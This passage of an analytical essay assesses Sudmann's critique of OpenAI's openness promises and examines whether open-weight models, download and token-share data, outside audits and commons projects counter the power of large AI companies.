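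A weaker complaint concerns the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the statement and that this worried scholars of nonprofit accountability. But the new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, matches the mission in the 2018 Charter. That mission also omits "safely", and the Charter addresses safety separately.

The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $14 million at the start of that year, according to a December 2026 New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). They consisted of about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, but *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports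 that it has approved a further $1 billion in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. Nearly all of its wealth depends on the value of the company it supervises. It could lose billions by stopping an important model, which is far from research "free from financial obligations".

Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued in 2024, saying that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company with himself as majority owner and chief executive, and that he had set up a public benefit corporation for this in September 2017. Musk runs a competitor, xAI, so neither side's account is disinterested. The case ended in May 2026 with a finding that he had sued too late, which left open whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The emails and testimony are more useful for Sudmann's question than the outcome.

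OpenAI's best defence is the cost of computing. By 2017 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars a year, and donors had given well under $200 million in total. If it matters that a safety-minded organisation is among the leaders, it is hard to see how a pure charity could have managed that. But the cost of computing only explains why OpenAI took investors' money, not why there should be no cap on their returns or why the public should not know what GPT-4 was trained on. The safety argument for secrecy is better than Sudmann allowed, though it would be more convincing if OpenAI had not also cited competition.

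In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (Business Today, 2026) reported that Altman published a long post at the same time, arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. He had written something similar to Musk eleven years earlier, so the post is probably more than advertising for the shares. Still, it is a promise about access. Under the 2025 terms, the foundation chooses the directors, so people who bought shares would not, and people who only use ChatGPT have no vote. In September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quoted Altman as saying that the listing would not come in 2026 because there was still much to do on safety and on cooperation with governments.

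### The wish to make the world calculable

Sudmann does not settle whether OpenAI's promise of openness was a PR stunt. He thinks it may be more productive to look beyond whether the company's practice matches its words and consider the question about instrumental rationality that ends the essay. The philosopher Max Horkheimer popularized a related term, instrumental reason, for thinking that looks for the most efficient means without examining the ends. Sudmann draws on Ed Finn, an American scholar who sees today's culture of algorithms as driven by a "desire to make the world effectively calculable". Finn was writing about algorithms in general, but Sudmann thinks deep learning strengthens this desire because it offers the prospect of predicting share prices, purchases and even deaths. It revives Leibniz's dream of a *mathesis universalis*, a universal science for understanding everything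 through calculation.

The comparison with Leibniz fits only in part. Leibniz hoped that people would one day settle disputes by calculating, in steps that anyone could check, but not even Deep Patient's developers could follow the steps it took. Such a system makes the world more predictable without making it more intelligible. The black box problem therefore complicates Sudmann's point about calculation, though he doesn't connect the two.

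The wider question deepens the criticism in one respect, because OpenAI assumed that more prediction and more automated thinking would be good for people as long as everyone got a share. If Finn is right, publishing every model and every line of code would only spread the habit of calculation further, so even a perfectly honest OpenAI could be criticized.

But the same criticism applies to Google, which had never promised to do without profit. Treating both companies as examples of calculating reason makes it irrelevant that OpenAI made such a promise and may have broken it. On balance, Sudmann is too lenient towards OpenAI in making this turn, particularly as he makes it in the essay's closing sentences and draws no conclusion about the company. He could have used the idea to ask who decides on the ends. In its Charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but its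 directors, whom humanity cannot remove, decide what that duty requires.

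## Does openly released AI counter the power of large companies?

Sudmann's doubts about OpenAI are part of a wider suspicion that a company can give away much of its AI without giving up any power. When he wrote, he mostly had in mind tools such as Google's TensorFlow, which are of little use without data and powerful computers. The suspicion may not apply to an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, because somebody else has already paid for the training.

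### What companies gain and what they keep

The essay mentions showing off and recruiting as companies' motives for releasing AI openly, and Sudmann adds others in his introduction to the 2019 book. Independent developers may improve a published tool at little cost to its owner. Researchers think highly of open source and want others to see their work. Google asks researchers to publish their results, and perhaps their code, in return for using its AI chips. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, describe a longer-term gain. Whoever controls a free library for building neural networks, such as PyTorch, influences which designs, working methods and tests become standard.

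Openly released AI tools can still be useful. Sudmann mentions a smartphone app, built with Google's TensorFlow library, that detects plant diseases in Africa even without an internet connection. Farmers can benefit from the app whatever Google's reasons for publishing the library.

But the farmer has no say in what Google builds next, which Sudmann considers the crucial point. Microsoft described democratizing AI as putting it into the hands of "every person and every organization", which promises access. Sudmann thinks democratizing a technology also means people can control it. He leaves open how, though state supervision is one possibility. Companies that advertise a democratic AI must at least be willing in principle to limit their own sovereignty or let outsiders intervene. He doubts this is in their interest, and takes their enthusiasm for the phrase as a strong sign that it poses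 little threat to them.

That last step is weaker than the rest. The companies embraced the phrase when it meant access, so their enthusiasm is little evidence of how they would respond to a demand for shared control. A company can also be wrong about what threatens it. If rivals offer a published model more cheaply than its developer does, the developer may lose business it expected to keep.

### The people behind the data

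Sudmann's other objection is that people lack control over their own data. In his example, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica exploited a gap in Facebook's rules between about 2012 and 2015. If your friend agreed to an app's terms, the app could get your personal information too, including private messages. People can't prevent this by being careful about what they agree to, so Sudmann is right to ask for standards that apply to everyone. He is a little too pessimistic when he finds it hard to think of any law that protects people from the misuse of data, since his own introduction mentions the European Union's data protection regulation.

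Sudmann claims that prejudice in AI comes mainly from the people who make and label the data. Alexander Monea's chapter in the book gives a better example of this than the chatbot Tay. According to Sudmann's summary, Monea finds racial bias in the picture collections that developers use to train image recognition, and adds that companies have mostly reacted by making race invisible in the system, as Google did with Google Photos.

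Both cases suggest that Sudmann puts too much of the blame on the people who supply data. A Mechanical Turk worker usually picks from categories someone else chose. Google decided how to deal with the bias in its product, and Microsoft decided to let Tay learn from strangers in public. The people who provide examples and labels contribute to a model's faults, but they can't decide whether the company releases it, and publishing the finished model would not give them that power.

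### Whether it is safer to share a dangerous button

Sudmann also responds to Bostrom's warning about the dangerous button by arguing that such a button is hard to keep to yourself, and he cites nuclear weapons as an example. He only wants to show that the matter is more complicated than Bostrom's remark suggests. He isn't equating AI with nuclear weapons or claiming that deterrence kept the peace in the Cold War.

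That is fair, but it doesn't follow that sharing is safer. Even if a secret will leak eventually, keeping it may give people several years to prepare. Nuclear weapons fit Bostrom's view quite well. The basic physics has been public for decades, yet only nine states have the weapons, partly because the material is so hard to make. Published weights are more like the finished product than the physics. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion adjustable numbers, and according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, it runs on two desktop computers.

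Sudmann's better point is that a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private, may not stay secret. In 2016, experts showed that someone who can send a model questions and collect the answers can copy it with close to 100% accuracy. Sudmann writes that a truly open AI would remove the reason to steal it but raise the question of how to prevent harmful uses, and he has no answer to that question. The owner of a closed model can at least block a user or withdraw the model, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

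Bostrom's 2017 position, which Sudmann reports in the introduction, is more careful than the remark about the button. Bostrom held that openness about safety measures or an organisation's goals can be good, that openness about source code need not be, and that developers should not disclose technologies that could cause considerable damage. Whether to release a system then depends on the system itself, and Smith and colleagues add that it also depends on the alternatives. They report that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available a model is, and that people also misuse closed models on a large scale. The additional risk from publishing the weights is small for a model that can only do what people can already get elsewhere, but could be very large for the first one that helps somebody build a weapon.

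Sudmann thinks it is perhaps short-sighted to regard the large companies as enemies of a democratic culture. He thinks the more urgent dangers are that undemocratic states could use AI to suppress opposition and that terrorists could use it for cyberattacks. He may be right, but these dangers overlap with the danger from large companies. His introduction mentions that Microsoft had worked with researchers from a Chinese military university on problems that commentators thought useful for state surveillance. Microsoft replied that the papers had as much or as little to do with surveillance as Wi-Fi does. Either way, a public with more control over Microsoft would also have had some influence on what that university learned.

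### Who makes the models that people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They often counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

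Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. By 2025 their share had become marginal. Among the most downloaded models, the share from companies of any kind fell from 69% to 37%, and the share from people with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. This looks like democratization, in the sense that more people can build AI.

But many of these people adapt a model that a company has trained. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released, thousands of volunteers taught it particular artistic styles. Three groups that mainly repackage models to run more efficiently accounted for 22% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues credited such downloads to the volunteers in one count and to the original developer in another. The volunteers control their own versions but depend on somebody with far more computing power for the next model.

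To see whether a few developers dominate, Longpre and colleagues squared each developer's share of downloads and added up the results, a standard measure of market concentration:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

With ten developers of equal size, H is 0.1. If one developer has 70% and three others have 10% each, H is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Concentration fell for several years but began to rise again in 2025, this time because of Chinese companies. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. The developers of two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, had 14% between them.

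The models have also become less open. The share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information on training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. Smith and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't even require the data itself, only sufficiently detailed information about it. Although the number of published models has grown enormously, Sudmann's concern about data has therefore become more pressing.

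### What people use and what they pay

Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve millions of people and another may never run. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The estimate comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue examined OpenRouter, which lets developers use models from many companies and handled just under 1% of the market. They measured usage in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes.

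From May to September 2025, OpenRouter's customers mostly chose closed models, although these cost about six times as much as open ones, which usually caught up in performance within three to six months. This is surprising because, as Nagle told MIT Sloan, the service attracts people who are relatively willing to use open models. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may want to avoid switching costs, trust a familiar brand or dislike foreign models. They estimate that customers across the market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models that were both cheaper and better, but this figure is bound to be rough because it is extrapolated from 1% of the market.

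The revenue figure adds little evidence of dominance because it follows almost entirely from the other two figures, for usage and price. Suppose open models process 20 of every 100 tokens at a price of 1, and closed models process the other 80 at a price of 6. Closed models then earn 480 out of 500, or 96% of revenue. Open models that force prices down will always look unimportant when measured by revenue.

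Usage has since shifted a great deal. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service, and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* put open-weight models at 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 36% in July. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reported 56% for August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported more than 70% in October. One can work out the price difference from the shares of tokens and spending:

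| Service and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of closed models relative to open ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | about 20% | under 5% | about 6 times |
| Vercel, July 2026 (Vercel) | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 times |
| Vercel, August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols) | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |

The average price of a token on Vercel's service fell by 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). This could have happened without any company lowering its prices. If closed models cost six times as much as open ones, the rise in open models' share of tokens from 36% to 56% would by itself reduce the average by about 24%.

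Patience nevertheless argues that open-weight models limit what the closed companies can charge, even without winning most of the market. This seems plausible, because any company with suitable computers can run a published model and compete on price. Mozilla notes that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. DeepSeek's customers can look for another company that runs the same weights, whereas OpenAI's customers would have to pay such an increase or change models. This limits a company's power in a way that Sudmann did not foresee when he wrote about published tools.

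It is less clear how much of the market has changed. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of the use of open models "incredibly imprecise". He says that Fireworks, a start-up that runs open models for other companies, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for models that customers have adapted, or more than 280 trillion a week. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion in one week of November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Neither OpenRouter nor Vercel covers people who use ChatGPT directly. Their figures are good evidence of a trend among developers who can switch easily, but not of anyone's share of the whole market.

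Chinese models accounted for 111 of those 210 trillion tokens. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that the narrowing gap is attracting American companies. The Chinese developers include large companies such as DeepSeek, which was seeking $7.4 billion from investors at a valuation of $74 billion. The main counterweight to large American companies is therefore other large companies, based in the kind of state that Sudmann considered the more urgent danger. Smith and colleagues cite users who found that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Skilled users can retrain a downloaded model to change this, but most people will use it unchanged.

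### Control over the next model

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up some control because it can't take them back, but it still decides what to publish. Three days before Meta released Muse Spark Open, it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept the weights to itself. Users of the open model can do almost anything with their copy, but they have no influence on what Meta trains next or whether it publishes again. Few could train a rival from scratch. Even for using open models, the obstacle developers named most often in Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 people was the cost of computing. The intermediaries between model companies and users may also change hands. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy one of them, OpenRouter.

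Sudmann's demand that companies accept outside intervention is therefore separate from publishing models, and there has been some progress on it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its work from within. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under voluntary commitments to the White House.

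Both arrangements are worthwhile because they give outsiders more insight into the companies. Assessors inside OpenAI may learn about models that nobody outside can download. But they work within a scope that OpenAI has agreed to, and being able to publish a finding doesn't let them stop a release. The auditors will work for the companies they audit. Both arrangements fall short of Sudmann's standard because the companies still make the decisions. A law that allowed a regulator to block a model would come closer to what he asks for, if voters could hold the regulator to account.

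### AI as a commons

Another possibility is to change who owns the models. In 2022, the media scholar Pieter Verdegem proposed in the journal *AI & Society* that AI should become a commons, a resource governed jointly by the people who depend on it. Mozilla describes two projects that go partway toward this. In one, a Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. This addresses computing power as well as access, because the consortium didn't have to wait for a company to train a model and give it away.

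A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. If the broadcaster had published the recordings, any large company could have trained on them, so control over the data here requires less openness. Sudmann asks for democratic standards for data, not for open data, and this project is a good reason to distinguish the two.

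Such projects do not yet do much to counter the power of large companies. Smith and colleagues observe that fully open models from universities and nonprofits usually get less attention and use than those of large companies. The Māori broadcaster can succeed without winning customers from Google, but a public model meant to replace ChatGPT would need enough money for computing every year to keep up.
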